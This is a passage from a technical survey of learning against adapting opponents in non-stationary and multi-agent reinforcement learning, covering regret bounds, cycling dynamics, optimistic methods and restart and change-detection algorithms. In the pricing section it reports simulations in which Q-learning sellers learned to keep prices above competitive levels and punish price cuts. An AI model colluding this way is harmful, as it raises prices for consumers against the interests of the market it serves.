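An opponent that changes often isn't necessarily difficult. If the other vehicle changes its probability every round but keeps it between 0.9 and 0.901, L is again a million, but C is at most 1,000. The regret is then about 2,000, and the learner is guaranteed about 0.898 a round.

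Moving from the steadiest opponent to the least steady raises the average regret by only 0.007 but lowers the benchmark by 0.5. Against the second and third opponents, a vehicle that always waits and learns nothing earns 0.4, slightly more than the guarantee. For the ten switches, the variation-budget formula gives a guarantee of about 0.63 a round, ignoring constants, because its dynamic-regret benchmark is 0.65. The formula gives no useful guarantee against the opponent that never settles.

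A single round can lower the benchmark for the whole run. If the other vehicle yields with probability 0.1 in one of the million rounds and 0.9 in all the others, the benchmark is 0.4.

The algorithm does better than this suggests, because the proof limits the gap between the learner's reward and its own optimistic value estimates, which can be well above the benchmark when the opponent plays less harmfully than it might. Tian and colleagues made the same observation about their earlier algorithm. Liu and colleagues also show that their bound holds if each stretch between restarts has its own benchmark, based only on the policies used in that stretch. A bad round then lowers the benchmark only for the stretch that contains it.

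### A √K rate at any speed

The February paper left open whether an opponent that never settles must cost the learner more than √K. The same four researchers claim in a later preprint that it needn't. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, present an algorithm whose empirical Nash-value regret is, with high probability, of order

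H^(3/2) × S × √(AK)

apart from logarithmic factors, where S now counts the states at all steps together. Neither C nor L appears in the bound. The opponent may react to everything that happened in earlier episodes, and may even see the learner's policy for the coming episode before choosing its own. But both must keep their policies fixed within an episode, and the learner must know K in advance.

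A 2025 √K result by Appel and Kosoy used a weaker benchmark, in which the opponent sees the learner's action before choosing its own. In a game where the learner has to guess which side of a coin the opponent will show, this lowers the benchmark from one half to zero.

The preprint also explains why the regret of epoch V-learning can't be brought below order K^(2/3). Suppose that in a state at the second step of a game, the learner loses nothing for the first 990,000 episodes and 1 in each of the last 10,000. A running average of the loss ends at only 0.01. The estimates passed back to the first step then add up to less than 100 over the last 10,000 episodes, although the learner loses 10,000. Forgetting faster shortens the delay, but the learner has to relearn more often. Liu and colleagues prove that for every fixed η up to one half, some opponent that switches at most once makes the Nash-value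 regret of epoch V-learning at least of order K^(2/3). The outer algorithm of the February paper avoids this for opponents with few switches, because it discards the old values and restarts epoch V-learning once the rewards fall too far short of the predictions.

The new algorithm replaces the single table of values with a huge collection of candidate tables, each predicting the learner's future loss from every state. It keeps a weight for each candidate, based on whole episodes, and a separate set of action preferences for each candidate in each state. To act, it mixes the candidates' preferences using weights that can differ from state to state. It chooses these mixing weights so that the predictions at successive steps stay consistent even under the worst possible next-state probabilities. Observations from different episodes can therefore count for or against a whole table, instead of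 slowly changing one entry at a time.

The algorithm is impractical for all but tiny games because it has to store a weight for every candidate table. With five steps, two states at each step and a million episodes, there are about 6 × 10^50 tables. Liu and colleagues leave open whether any efficient algorithm can achieve the same rate. Their bound is also larger than the best known lower bound by a factor of √(HS), or about 7 in this example. They report that OpenAI's GPT-6 materially influenced parts of the algorithm and proofs, and that they checked all the mathematics themselves.

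If the proof holds, a steady opponent no longer gives the learner a better rate in K, though the bound can still be smaller. For a fixed opponent, the February bound is of order H^(5/2)√(SAK), which is smaller than the new bound if S is greater than H². With 100 states and five steps, it is half as large. Only the February algorithm could run on a game of that size, so in practice a designer still gets a rate of √K against a steady opponent and K^(2/3) in the worst case.

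### The price of treating a partner as an enemy

A faster rate doesn't raise the benchmark. Suppose two companies repeatedly choose between a new technical standard and an old one. Each earns 1 if both choose the new standard, 0.25 if both choose the old one and nothing if they choose differently:

| | Partner: new | Partner: old |
|---|---|---|
| Learner: new | 1 | 0 |
| Learner: old | 0 | 0.25 |

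A learner that chooses the new standard with probability 0.2 earns 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 if the partner chooses new, and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 if it chooses old. No other policy guarantees more, so V* is 0.2. With a partner willing to choose the new standard, the learner could earn 1, five times V*. Even settling on the old standard would give both companies more than V*.

With empirical Nash-value regret, the benchmark depends on how consistent the partner is. The benchmark is 1 if the partner always chooses new, and 0.8 if the partner's probability of choosing new varies between 0.8 and 1. If the partner chooses new in all rounds but one, the benchmark drops to 0.2, because it is calculated as if the partner could have chosen old in any round.

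In this one-step game the learner can do better by using Exp3, which would keep its reward close to that of always choosing new, which is almost 1. But if the companies reach this choice only after a long sequence of joint decisions, Tian and colleagues' lower bound rules out such a guarantee in general, and the learner may have only the minimax benchmarks left.

Accepting that benchmark makes sense against a real enemy, since no policy can guarantee more. Here the partner gains nothing by harming the learner, yet if both companies protect themselves by choosing the new standard with probability 0.2, each earns 0.2 a round forever. Neither has any external regret, because both standards earn 0.2 against that policy.

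## Whether agents that learn together slow down

A learner that guards against the worst case gives up much of what it could gain from a cooperative partner. Assuming a variation budget allows stronger guarantees, but only if the other agents change little enough. Defenders of the assumption expect learning agents to settle down as they approach good policies. Sceptics reply that each agent's learning gives the others new reasons to change.

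### Step sizes and path length

An agent's step size limits how far its policy can move in one round, and therefore limits its path length. The table applies the Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) rate to four agents. It drops constants and sets the budget at its maximum, 1.5 times the path length.

| Largest move in round t | Path length over a million rounds | Average loss over a million rounds | Average loss over 100 million rounds |
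|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.005 | 5,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1/√t | 2,000 | 0.14 | 0.067 |
| 1/t | 14 | 0.028 | 0.0066 |

When an agent's moves shrink like 1/√t, the average loss falls only like 1/T^(1/6). When the moves have constant size c, the average loss stays at order c^(1/3), so halving c divides the loss by only about 1.26, and halving the loss requires cutting c to an eighth.

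These figures are upper limits. An agent with a constant step size stops moving once the term that the step size multiplies reaches zero, so the dispute is about whether this happens when agents learn from each other.

### Circling in matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins 1 if the coins match, and the other wins 1 if they differ. Let a be the first player's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, which ranges from −1 to 1, and let b be the same quantity for the second player. If both players follow the gradient of their own reward with step size η, then in each round

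a ← a + ηb

b ← b − ηa

where any value beyond −1 or 1 is cut back to that limit. The only equilibrium is a = b = 0. From anywhere else the players circle around it, and their squared distance from it grows by a factor of 1 + η² each round.

With η = 0.01 and a starting distance of 0.1, the players reach the limits after about 46,000 rounds. After that, each player goes from always heads to always tails and back about every 630 rounds. Each has a path length of about 6,200 over a million rounds. A third party playing against one of them would have a loss bound of about 0.15 per round, or 0.12 if η were halved.

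Each player wins about half the rounds, and any fixed policy would have done about as well, so each player's external regret per round is close to zero. Each player's dynamic regret is about 0.32 per round for any small step size, because smaller steps slow the players' circling without changing its shape.

The result depends on a detail of the algorithm. In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2019) studied a version in which each player adds up its past payoffs without limits and applies the limits only when turning the total into a policy. They proved that in zero-sum games with two actions each, external regret grows like √T for every fixed step size, even though play doesn't settle.

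In matching pennies, this version also drifts less. A player's total can rise far above the level at which it always shows heads, and must fall back to that level before the player changes its strategy. Each circuit therefore takes longer than the one before, and the path length is about √(2T), or 1,400 over a million rounds. The average movement per round goes to zero even though the players never settle or reduce their step size.

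*Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) extends the √T regret bound to versions of rock-paper-scissors with any number of actions. This extension requires a large enough constant step size and two players that learn symmetrically.

### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

With three actions, play can be much less regular. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, modelled two players who use reinforcement learning to adjust how often they choose rock, paper and scissors. When the game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss, the model displays Hamiltonian chaos. The motion doesn't die down, as in a mechanical system without friction. From some starting points, tiny differences grow until the paths look unrelated, while from others the path is simple. They also found that play can be chaotic for a while when the game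 isn't zero-sum.

That model assumes perfect memory of past payoffs. *Coupled Replicator Equations* adds forgetting and finds repeating cycles, intermittency (quiet stretches interrupted by bursts) and chaos. Many later papers prove that ordinary learning algorithms diverge or keep returning to earlier policies, according to the review in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games* (2021).

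Chaotic behavior uses no more of a variation budget than a regular cycle at the same speed, since both have the same path length. Chaos matters to a learner that tries to predict the other agent instead of only discarding old data. Intermittency, where slow periods alternate with bursts of fast change, is a problem for both approaches, because an agent that measured drift during a slow period would set its budget too low for the next burst.

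### Learners that anticipate the next payoff

A small change to the algorithm can stop the circling. An optimistic learner, in the sense used for games, acts on a guess about the next payoff, usually that it will equal the last one. (This has nothing to do with the optimistic value estimates used for exploration.) In matching pennies, the first player's update becomes

a ← a + η × (2 × current b − previous b)

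and the second player's changes in the same way. The distance from equilibrium now shrinks by a fraction of about η²/2 each round, as fast as it grew before. Starting from a distance of 1, each player has a total path length of about 130 with η = 0.01 and about 13 with η = 0.1, however long the run. The faster learners drift less in total because they complete fewer circuits before they settle.

Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, identified the property that makes such methods stable. For any sequence of payoffs, the learner's external regret satisfies

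regret ≤ α + β × Σ (change in payoffs)² − γ × Σ (change in own policy)²

where α, β and γ are constants. The last term means that a learner that moves a lot must have low regret, unless its payoffs also changed a lot.

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2022), in *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games*, turned this property into a limit on movement. In a two-player game, one player's payoffs change by no more than the other player's policy does. Adding the two players' inequalities therefore sets each player's movement against the other's payoff changes. If γ is at least 2β, at least half of the negative term remains. In a zero-sum game, the two regrets can't add up to less than zero, because each player's best fixed policy does at least as well as its average policy. So

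Σ (first player's move)² + Σ (second player's move)² ≤ 4α/γ

Optimistic mirror descent, a standard method, has α = Ω/η and γ = 1/(8η), where η is the step size and Ω depends on the number of actions and on how the method measures distance between policies. The step size cancels, so the limit is 32Ω for any η up to 1/4. With two actions and a common choice of distance, Ω is about 0.69 and the limit is about 22 for a run of any length.

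This limit on the sum of squared moves is weaker than a limit on the path length, because squaring makes small moves count for very little. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the path length is at most √(22T), or about 4,700 over a million rounds. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the drift formula then gives an average loss of about 0.13. This loss falls like 1/T^(1/6), the same rate as for steps of 1/√t. The bound on the path length can be far above the actual length, which was 13 and 130 in the matching pennies examples.

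The players may use different versions of optimistic mirror descent. Anagnostides and colleagues also cover some games with more players, such as networks of two-player games whose payoffs always add up to the same total. They prove a similar result for ordinary mirror descent in potential games. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) bounds the squared movement of an adaptive optimistic gradient method.

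This is the best theoretical evidence that co-adapting agents slow down, but it makes the demanding assumption that each player learns, after every round, the exact expected payoff of every action it could have taken. At the merge, each vehicle would have to know the other's probability of yielding, but it sees only whether the other yielded. Agents can also converge very slowly even if their squared movement is bounded. *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (2025) notes that one popular optimistic method doesn't always converge. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) cites lower bounds that limit how fast a method of this kind settles, proved with a game that has only two actions per player.

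Outside these classes of games, no efficient method can guarantee that all players' external regret vanishes and their policies converge. Such policies would have to converge to a Nash equilibrium, and Anagnostides and colleagues point out that known hardness results rule out reaching one within a polynomial number of rounds in general games.

Low external regret doesn't solve the problem either. Syrgkanis and colleagues prove that in any game with finitely many actions, players that use an optimistic method with a step size of order 1/T^(1/4) each have external regret of order T^(1/4) over T rounds. For two players with two actions each, this regret is at most about 150 over a million rounds, or 0.00015 a round. But the proof only limits each player's movement to 0.063 a round, so the path length could be 63,000. The drift formula then gives an average loss of 0.32, and halving that loss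 takes about 4,100 times as many rounds.

### Pricing agents that stop exploring

Designers can also make agents settle by having them explore less over time. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated competing sellers that used Q-learning with declining exploration. The agents consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level without communicating.

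Fading exploration reduces drift because agents make fewer random choices for the others to react to. Suppose each agent picks a random price with probability e^(−t/100,000) in period t. It then picks randomly about 100,000 times in total, however long the run, and the probability falls to 1 per cent after about 460,000 periods. By then the agents mostly see the same few combinations of prices, so they have little reason to change which price they rate best.

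How soon that happens in calendar time depends on how often prices change. At one price a minute, 460,000 periods take about 320 days, and at one an hour, they take more than 50 years. *Artificial Collusion* similarly objects that Q-learning in these studies reaches collusive outcomes only on timescales that don't matter for the firm's objective. It also objects that the competitors all commit to the same algorithm and start at the same time. In a real market, a new seller could start exploring just as the others had stopped. The simulations show that a common schedule can make agents settle, but they are weak evidence that competing firms' agents would settle by themselves.

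Agents can still react to each other after their policies have settled. Calvano and colleagues found that their sellers kept prices high by punishing price cuts for a limited time and then gradually returning to cooperation. This behavior can be a fixed policy, like tit-for-tat, and it looks like drift only to a learner whose state omits recent prices.

### Deep learners on a grid

Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents that estimate Q-values with a neural network. The agents had to reach a common goal on a square grid 8 to 32 squares wide, and they filled between 3 and 50 per cent of the squares. Each of the 19 combinations of grid size and density ran for up to 1,500 episodes with 50 random seeds.

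Whether the agents settled depended heavily on size and crowding. With 16 agents on a grid 16 squares wide, they quickly learned to coordinate reliably. With 18 agents on a grid 24 squares wide, they repeatedly lost and regained coordination. With 36 agents on the larger grid, the measure of drift kept growing throughout training. Exploration faded on a schedule in every case, so that alone wasn't enough to make the agents settle within 1,500 episodes.

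At the highest densities, drift appeared to weaken by this measure, but the agents almost never all reached the goal, so little drift can also mean that the agents are stuck.

Yamaguchi measured drift indirectly, by how much the errors in the agents' reward predictions varied. Such errors can vary for other reasons, such as when an agent reaches an unfamiliar part of the grid. All the agents also shared one network, which received a label identifying the agent it was controlling. The experiment is good evidence that deep learners may fail to settle, but weaker evidence that drift in the other agents' policies is the cause. It provides little evidence about agents with separate owners and separate networks.

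### How long learned behaviour stays useful

Even if the other agents don't settle, their learning rate affects how long a learner's knowledge lasts. *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (Malenfant, 2026) considers patterns that appear in most of a learner's successful episodes, such as fetching a key and then opening a door. A pattern's coverage is the share of successful episodes that contain it. As the other agents learn, different ways of succeeding may become more common, which lowers the pattern's coverage.

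Suppose the coverage starts m above the lowest acceptable level, a share p₀ of episodes succeed at the start, and an episode has at most K transitions. The other agent's policy changes by at most δ per episode, measured as half the summed change in its action probabilities. After E episodes, the distribution of whole episodes has changed by at most KδE. In the worst case, all of this change falls on the successful episodes, which make up only p₀ of the total, so the coverage falls by at most KδE/p₀. The pattern is therefore safe for at least

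mp₀ / (Kδ)

episodes, rounded down. With m = 0.1, p₀ = 0.5, K = 20 and δ = 0.0001, that is 25 episodes. If δ is proportional to the other agent's learning rate, halving that rate doubles the guaranteed lifetime.

The actual lifetime can be much longer, or infinite if the other agent stops learning or its behaviour cycles. Malenfant proves that it is inversely proportional to the learning rate only if the other agent keeps changing in a direction that erodes the pattern. In one example, the other agent chooses between a route that preserves the pattern and one that bypasses it, and the bypass gives 1 more reward. The agent starts by preserving the pattern 90 per cent of the time and follows the exact gradient of its reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, it preserves the pattern less than 80 per cent of the time after about 68 episodes, and with 0.05 after about 135. For the larger rate, the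 general theorem gives a range of 9 to 247 episodes.

In simulations of a small corridor, the lifetime was almost exactly inversely proportional to the learning rate. Malenfant designed the corridor to have an exact solution, so the close fit is a check on the mathematics and doesn't show that typical partners behave this way.

Halving the other agent's speed can double the lifetime of a pattern but lowers the regret bound by a factor of only 1.26. The difference arises because the regret bound is for a learner that keeps relearning. When drift halves, the best block length grows by a factor of 1.59, and the regret per round from relearning is inversely proportional to the square root of the block length.

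### When drift feeds on drift

Speed limits on individual agents leave out how the agents affect each other. As an illustration, let d₁ and d₂ be the average amounts by which two agents' policies change per round. Each agent would change by up to b even if the other stood still, and changes by up to g more for every unit by which the other changes:

d₁ ≤ b + g·d₂

d₂ ≤ b + g·d₁

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives d₁ ≤ b + gb + g²d₁. If g is below 1, this simplifies to

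d₁ ≤ b / (1 − g)

and the same limit applies to d₂. With b = 0.01, the limit is 0.02 for g = 0.5 and 0.1 for g = 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the inequalities give no limit.

With more agents, weak reactions add up. If each of N agents reacts to the changes of all the others, the limit becomes b/(1 − (N − 1)g). For g = 0.1 and b = 0.01, the limit is about 0.011 with two agents, 0.02 with six and 0.1 with ten, and there is no finite limit with eleven.

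The same effect occurs in a simple market. Several sellers with no costs each choose a quantity, and the market price is 1 minus the total quantity. A seller's best response is half the difference between 1 and the others' total, so its quantity changes by half as much as that total does. If two sellers start at 0.4 and both best-respond every round, they move to 0.3, 0.35 and 0.325, and converge to one third. If three sellers start at 0.4, they all drop to 0.1, return to 0.4, and keep alternating between the two quantities forever.

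Smaller steps help the three sellers settle. If each moves halfway to its best response, they go from 0.4 to the equilibrium of 0.25 in one round and stay there. In matching pennies, smaller steps only made the players circle more slowly. So whether slower learning makes a system settle depends on the game as well as the agents.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence Analysis of the Best Response Algorithm for Time-Varying Games*, prove a rigorous result of this kind. They consider N agents that each minimise a cost and best-respond to the others' previous actions. L measures how strongly the others' actions affect the slope of an agent's cost, and m measures how strongly the game pulls play towards its single equilibrium. Let

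ρ = L√(N − 1) / m

If ρ is below 1, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by at least a factor of ρ each round. The agents' total movement is then at most (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times their initial distance from the equilibrium, which is 3 times for ρ = 0.5 and 19 times for ρ = 0.9. The agents settle because they affect each other only weakly, even though they jump straight to their best responses.

The costs may also change over time, which moves the equilibrium. Apart from a term for the starting position, the average squared distance from the equilibrium is at most the average squared movement of the equilibrium divided by (1 − ρ)². If the equilibrium moves by 0.01 a round, the typical distance is at most about 0.02 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.1 for ρ = 0.9, as in the illustration.

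In Wang and colleagues' simulations, play could oscillate when ρ was too large, which they take as a sign that the condition is tight. But the condition isn't necessary for convergence. The two sellers above converge even though the theorem doesn't apply to them, since L = m = 1 makes ρ exactly 1.

### Budgets for the game and budgets for the players

Wang and colleagues work on time-varying games, where variation budgets are also used. These budgets usually measure changes in the game, such as shifts in demand, and leave out changes in the players' policies. In matching pennies, the game never changes, so the budget is zero even though the players' policies keep cycling forever.

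Jiang, Cui and colleagues (2023) prove a regret bound of order Δ^(1/4)T^(3/4) for Markov games in *A Black-box Approach for Non-stationary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. Δ is the total change in the game's rewards and next-state probabilities for each combination of all players' actions, without averaging over the other players' policies. Regret is the sum over all episodes of the most that any player could have gained by deviating. The theorem covers a setting where all the players run the same algorithm, as when every driver follows one navigation app. It therefore doesn't let a learner assume that unknown opponents change slowly just because the game is stable.

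Crippa, Gur and Light (2025), in *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems*, explicitly separate change in the game from change in the players. They consider players whose average regret vanishes even against a benchmark that can switch actions a limited number of times. This guarantee is stronger than vanishing external regret, but in a fixed game, where only the players can change, both allow the same long-run mixtures of joint actions. The stronger guarantee therefore doesn't show that the players settle either.

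One of their examples also shows a drawback of slowing down. An opponent that slows down is easy to learn about, but it is slow to respond when the market changes. In the example, two sellers use Exp3 to choose between a price of 1 and a price of 2. The higher price is better in the first half of the season and the lower one in the second, when customers become more sensitive to price. Averaged over 750 simulations, the sellers moved towards the higher price in the first half but failed to switch fully to the lower one afterwards. By then, they had half a season of evidence in favour of the higher price.

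In some games, players become predictable when the game changes slowly. Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2018), in *Learning in Time-Varying Games*, study players that use mirror descent when each round's game has a single equilibrium that attracts players strongly enough. If the games change slowly enough, the players' average distance from the moving equilibrium goes to zero. Duvocelle and colleagues also warn that learning with vanishing external regret can cycle forever in zero-sum games, without ever coming within some minimum distance of an equilibrium.

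A learner in a changing market with co-adapting rivals needs a variation budget that covers both the market's changes and the rivals' learning. If the market changes by 10 in total over a run and the rivals' learning changes the learner's rewards by up to 3,000, almost all of the budget has to cover the rivals.

### People and language models as partners

Human partners may cycle too. *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* investigates this in a continuous-time experiment with people playing games like rock-paper-scissors. In theory, the population's mix of choices should cycle, and the cycles may shrink towards an equilibrium or persist. For a variation budget, it would be useful to measure how far people's choice probabilities move per round and whether those moves get smaller with experience.

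People can also adapt within an episode, and so can language-model agents, because the model's output depends on the text of the interaction so far. Malenfant's lifetime result assumes that the other agents keep their policies fixed during each episode, so any memory or learning within the episode must be part of the state. A language-model agent that starts every episode with the same model and an empty record has the same policy each time, like tit-for-tat, so it adds nothing to the path length however strongly it reacts.

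A new model release can change an agent's policy all at once. Suppose a company replaces its agent's model every 100,000 rounds in a game with a single state and payoffs between 0 and 1. Each release can change the learner's expected rewards by at most 1, so ten releases over a million rounds use a variation budget of at most 10. The drift formula then gives an average loss of about 0.02, compared with about 0.17 when the agent's policy moves by 0.01 every round. But the best block length for this budget is about 2,200 rounds, so the learner could lose the full payoff of 1 in each of the 2,200 rounds after every release and still have an average loss of about 0.02.

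## Whether an agent can find out how fast the others change

The simplest algorithms for a drifting environment restart on a fixed schedule, and the best schedule depends on the total drift over the run. A designer who doesn't control the other agents has to guess that total in advance.

Suppose the designer sets the block length for a drift of Δ, but the true drift is k times as large. The regret from relearning is still Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3), because it depends only on the block length. The regret from stale data is proportional to the true drift, so it rises from that same amount to k times as much. With a block length set for the true drift, each would be k^(1/3)Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3).

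| True drift as a multiple of assumed drift | Regret with the wrong block length | Regret with the right block length |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1.001 | 0.2 |
| 1/8 | 1.125 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 9 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 20 |

Overestimating the drift is safer than underestimating it. Assuming eight times the true drift adds an eighth to the regret, while assuming an eighth of it more than doubles the regret. Over a million rounds, a learner that assumes a drift of 1 has no guarantee if the true drift is 100, although a learner that knew the true drift would have a regret of only about 0.09 a round.

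The same thing happens in MDPs. Cheung and colleagues show that if the designer sets the window and the widening in SWUCRL2-CW without using the budget, the regret bound grows in proportion to Δ instead of its fourth root. The guarantee then disappears once Δ reaches the order of T^(1/4), which is about 32 for a million steps.

### Trying out several restart rates

A learner can treat the choice of settings as a separate bandit problem instead of guessing. Cheung and colleagues call this bandit-over-reinforcement-learning. They divide the run into phases of equal length. At the start of each phase, a master algorithm picks a window length and an amount of confidence widening, and SWUCRL2-CW restarts with them. The master algorithm then uses the phase's total reward as the reward for that choice.

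Each phase begins in the state where the last one ended, so the master algorithm's earlier choices affect its later payoffs. Plain Exp3's guarantee doesn't cover such payoffs, so Cheung and colleagues use Exp3.P, a variant whose guarantee does. The regret is of order Δ^(1/4)T^(3/4), the same as with a known budget.

Mao and colleagues apply the idea to RestartQ-UCB in Double-Restart Q-UCB. For one-step episodes and a million rounds, the algorithm uses 1,000 phases of 1,000 rounds and chooses among eight restart rates, each about 2.7 times the one before. Eight are enough because a slightly wrong block length reduces performance only slightly.

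But here, not knowing the budget does worsen the rate, adding a term of order H^(3/4)T^(3/4), where H is the episode length. For one-step episodes and phases of L rounds, the master makes T/L choices. Its regret is about √(T/L) times the reward of one phase, or √(TL) in total. Shorter phases reduce this regret, but no block can be longer than its phase, so relearning adds at least about T/√L. Both terms equal T^(3/4) at L = √T. Over a million rounds, that is a regret of about 0.03 per round, compared with 0.01 when the drift is known to be 1. Once Δ exceeds T^(1/4), the ordinary drift term is larger and the extra one hardly matters. Mao and colleagues think the extra term is probably unavoidable with this approach.

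### Learning at several timescales at once

*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) removes the extra term with an algorithm called MASTER. It runs copies of one base learner for different lengths of time and restarts them all when their results suggest that the environment has changed.

The base learner can be almost any optimistic algorithm for a fixed environment. In each round it must supply an estimate of the best achievable reward. As long as there has been little drift, this estimate must satisfy two conditions:

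- It is not below the lowest value that the best achievable reward has had so far, except by at most the drift.
- On average, it exceeds the reward received by at most ρ(t) plus the drift, where ρ(t) is the base learner's bound on average regret after t rounds and typically shrinks like 1/√t.

In a block of 1,024 rounds, for example, MASTER schedules one copy for the whole block. It also schedules a fresh copy with probability 1/2 for each of the four stretches of 256 rounds, with probability 1/4 for each of the 16 stretches of 64 rounds, and so on for every power of two. In any round, only the shortest scheduled copy acts and learns, while the longer ones pause. Short copies can reveal large changes quickly, while long copies collect enough data to reveal small ones.

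MASTER then applies two tests:

1. When a copy finishes, Test 1 compares the average reward during its stretch with the lowest optimistic estimate since the block began. A much higher reward means that something has improved.
2. After every round, Test 2 compares the optimistic estimates with the rewards, both averaged over the block so far. A large shortfall means that something has got worse.

Suppose the learner at the merge is going and the other vehicle stops yielding. The learner's rewards fall well below the estimate of about 0.9, which is what Test 2 checks for. Now suppose the learner is waiting and the other vehicle starts to yield. Waiting still earns 0.4, so the old copy's rewards don't change. But a fresh copy tries going and earns about 0.9, far above the old estimate, which is what Test 1 checks for.

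With L now standing for the number of changes plus one, the dynamic regret is of order

min(√(LT), Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T)

and the learner needs to know neither L nor Δ. For the single drop in q over two million rounds, √(LT) is 2,000, compared with about 15,000 from the variation-budget formula. Wei and Luo point out that earlier methods with a fixed restart period, window or discount reached L^(1/3)T^(2/3) at best, even when they knew L. For linear MDPs, MASTER also improves on the T^(3/4) rate that earlier methods achieved with a known budget. In MDPs without episodes, though, it needs to know the largest diameter, or the extra T^(3/4) term returns.

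Mao and colleagues object that MASTER uses a lot of memory because it maintains many copies. MASTER's regret also grows faster with the episode length H, as H^(5/3) rather than the H of their algorithm.

### Thresholds that no reward can reach

Wei and Luo's rates leave out constants and logarithms. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, put them back. Rewards and estimates lie between 0 and 1, so neither test can ever measure a gap larger than 1. But after t rounds of a block, Test 2 requires a gap of at least

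18 × (log₂T + 1) × ln(T/δ) × ρ(t)

where δ is the allowed probability of failure and ρ(t) is at least 1/√t. Test 1 uses 54 in place of 18, with the length of the copy's stretch as t. For a million rounds, the threshold for Test 2 never falls below 5.2, even if δ is nearly 1. MASTER therefore can't detect any change in a run of that length, however drastically the other agents behave.

Gerogiannis and colleagues conclude that detection is ineffective for horizons shorter than 1.24 billion rounds, or about 39 years at one decision a second. That minimum applies only to Test 1. By the same formula, Test 2 could trigger from about 80 million rounds, but only if the estimate were 1 and the reward 0 throughout. The proof of MASTER's guarantee needs a small δ, and setting δ = 1/T raises the two minimums to about 7 billion and 460 million rounds. Smaller gaps need longer runs. Gerogiannis and colleagues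 put the minimum at about 313 billion rounds if the gap can't exceed 0.1.

The regret bound is even less useful in practice. With its constants included, it exceeds T until the horizon passes 4 × 10^14 rounds, or about 13 million years at one decision a second. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for shorter runs, though MASTER may still perform well in them. A designer could lower the thresholds, but that would cause more false alarms and the proof would no longer apply.

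### How change detectors compared

If its tests never trigger, MASTER behaves like an algorithm that restarts at random, except that a paused copy can resume with its old data. Gerogiannis and colleagues compared MASTER with other methods on bandits with five options, whose payoffs stayed constant between changes. The changes came either at even intervals or at random times. They used horizons of up to 100,000 rounds and averaged the results over 4,000 runs.

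In one problem, each change moved the average payoffs of randomly chosen options by 0.1 to 0.4. In a harder one, the worst option became the best by a margin of 0.005 to 0.05 while the others stayed the same. A good learner rarely tries the worst option, so it is unlikely to detect such a change.

The competing methods used a statistical change detector, which checks whether an option's past payoffs fit two averages, one before some moment and one after, much better than a single average. If they do, the learner restarts. One version, GLRklUCB, also forces the learner to try every option from time to time.

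MASTER declared no changes in any setting, which was inevitable at 100,000 rounds, so the regret figures are more informative. On the first problem, MASTER's regret was close to that of a learner that restarted with probability 0.05 in every round. GLRklUCB had much lower regret, and in all but one setting it also beat a random-restart method that knew how often changes occurred. Two simpler detectors without forced exploration had even lower regret. On the harder problem, the detectors again had the lowest regret.

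But the detectors missed many changes. With ten evenly spaced changes in the first problem, GLRklUCB declared about eight on average, but in the harder problem it declared about one. With 1,000 changes in the first problem, it declared 137, so it missed at least 86 per cent of them.

Detecting a change of ε in an option's payoff takes about 1/ε² tries, so a learner that loses ε on each try loses about 1/ε before it detects the change. That loss is about 10 for a change of 0.1 and about 100 for a change of 0.01. Smaller changes can therefore cause more total loss, even though they cause less per round. The experiments also favored the detectors, because payoffs stayed constant between changes. An agent that learns in small steps may never produce a clear shift from one constant payoff to another.

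### Newer ways to restart

Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, object that RestartQ-UCB discards everything it has learned at each restart and restarts even when its policy still works. Their partial restart raises each learned Q-value by the most the true value could have changed, instead of resetting it to the highest possible reward. This method still requires the variation budgets.

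Their adaptive restart doesn't need the budgets. It measures how many episodes the first round of learning took and uses that as a window. The learner restarts if

current reward × N < reward while learning + best reward × (N − 1)

where the rewards are totals per window and N is the number of windows left. Suppose the learner earned 20 in the window when it was learning, has earned 100 in its best window and now earns 90. Restarting pays if more than eight windows remain.

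The rule assumes that a restart will bring back the best reward seen so far. If q at the merge falls from 0.9 to 0.5, going is still the best policy, but the rule triggers a restart unless the run is nearly over. The rule can also miss an improvement. If the learner is waiting and the other vehicle starts to yield, the learner's reward doesn't fall, so nothing triggers a restart.

A third method, the selective restart, adjusts only the Q-values along the path that led to a particular state and action. It decides when to do so by comparing the latest change in the results there with the largest possible change in the true value. Nonaka and colleagues report that, in experiments, their methods cut dynamic regret by 74 per cent on randomly generated MDPs and 91 per cent on the combination lock, compared with RestartQ-UCB. Neither test environment contained a second learner.

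Many practical agents adjust a policy directly instead of always taking the action with the highest Q-value. In *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL*, Jali, Pathak and colleagues (2025) give what they believe is the first guarantee under drift for a method of this kind that doesn't estimate next-state probabilities. A critic quickly estimates how good each action is, and an actor slowly shifts the policy towards the better ones. At each restart, the policy goes back to choosing actions uniformly at random. A second version finds its settings with the bandit-over-learning approach.

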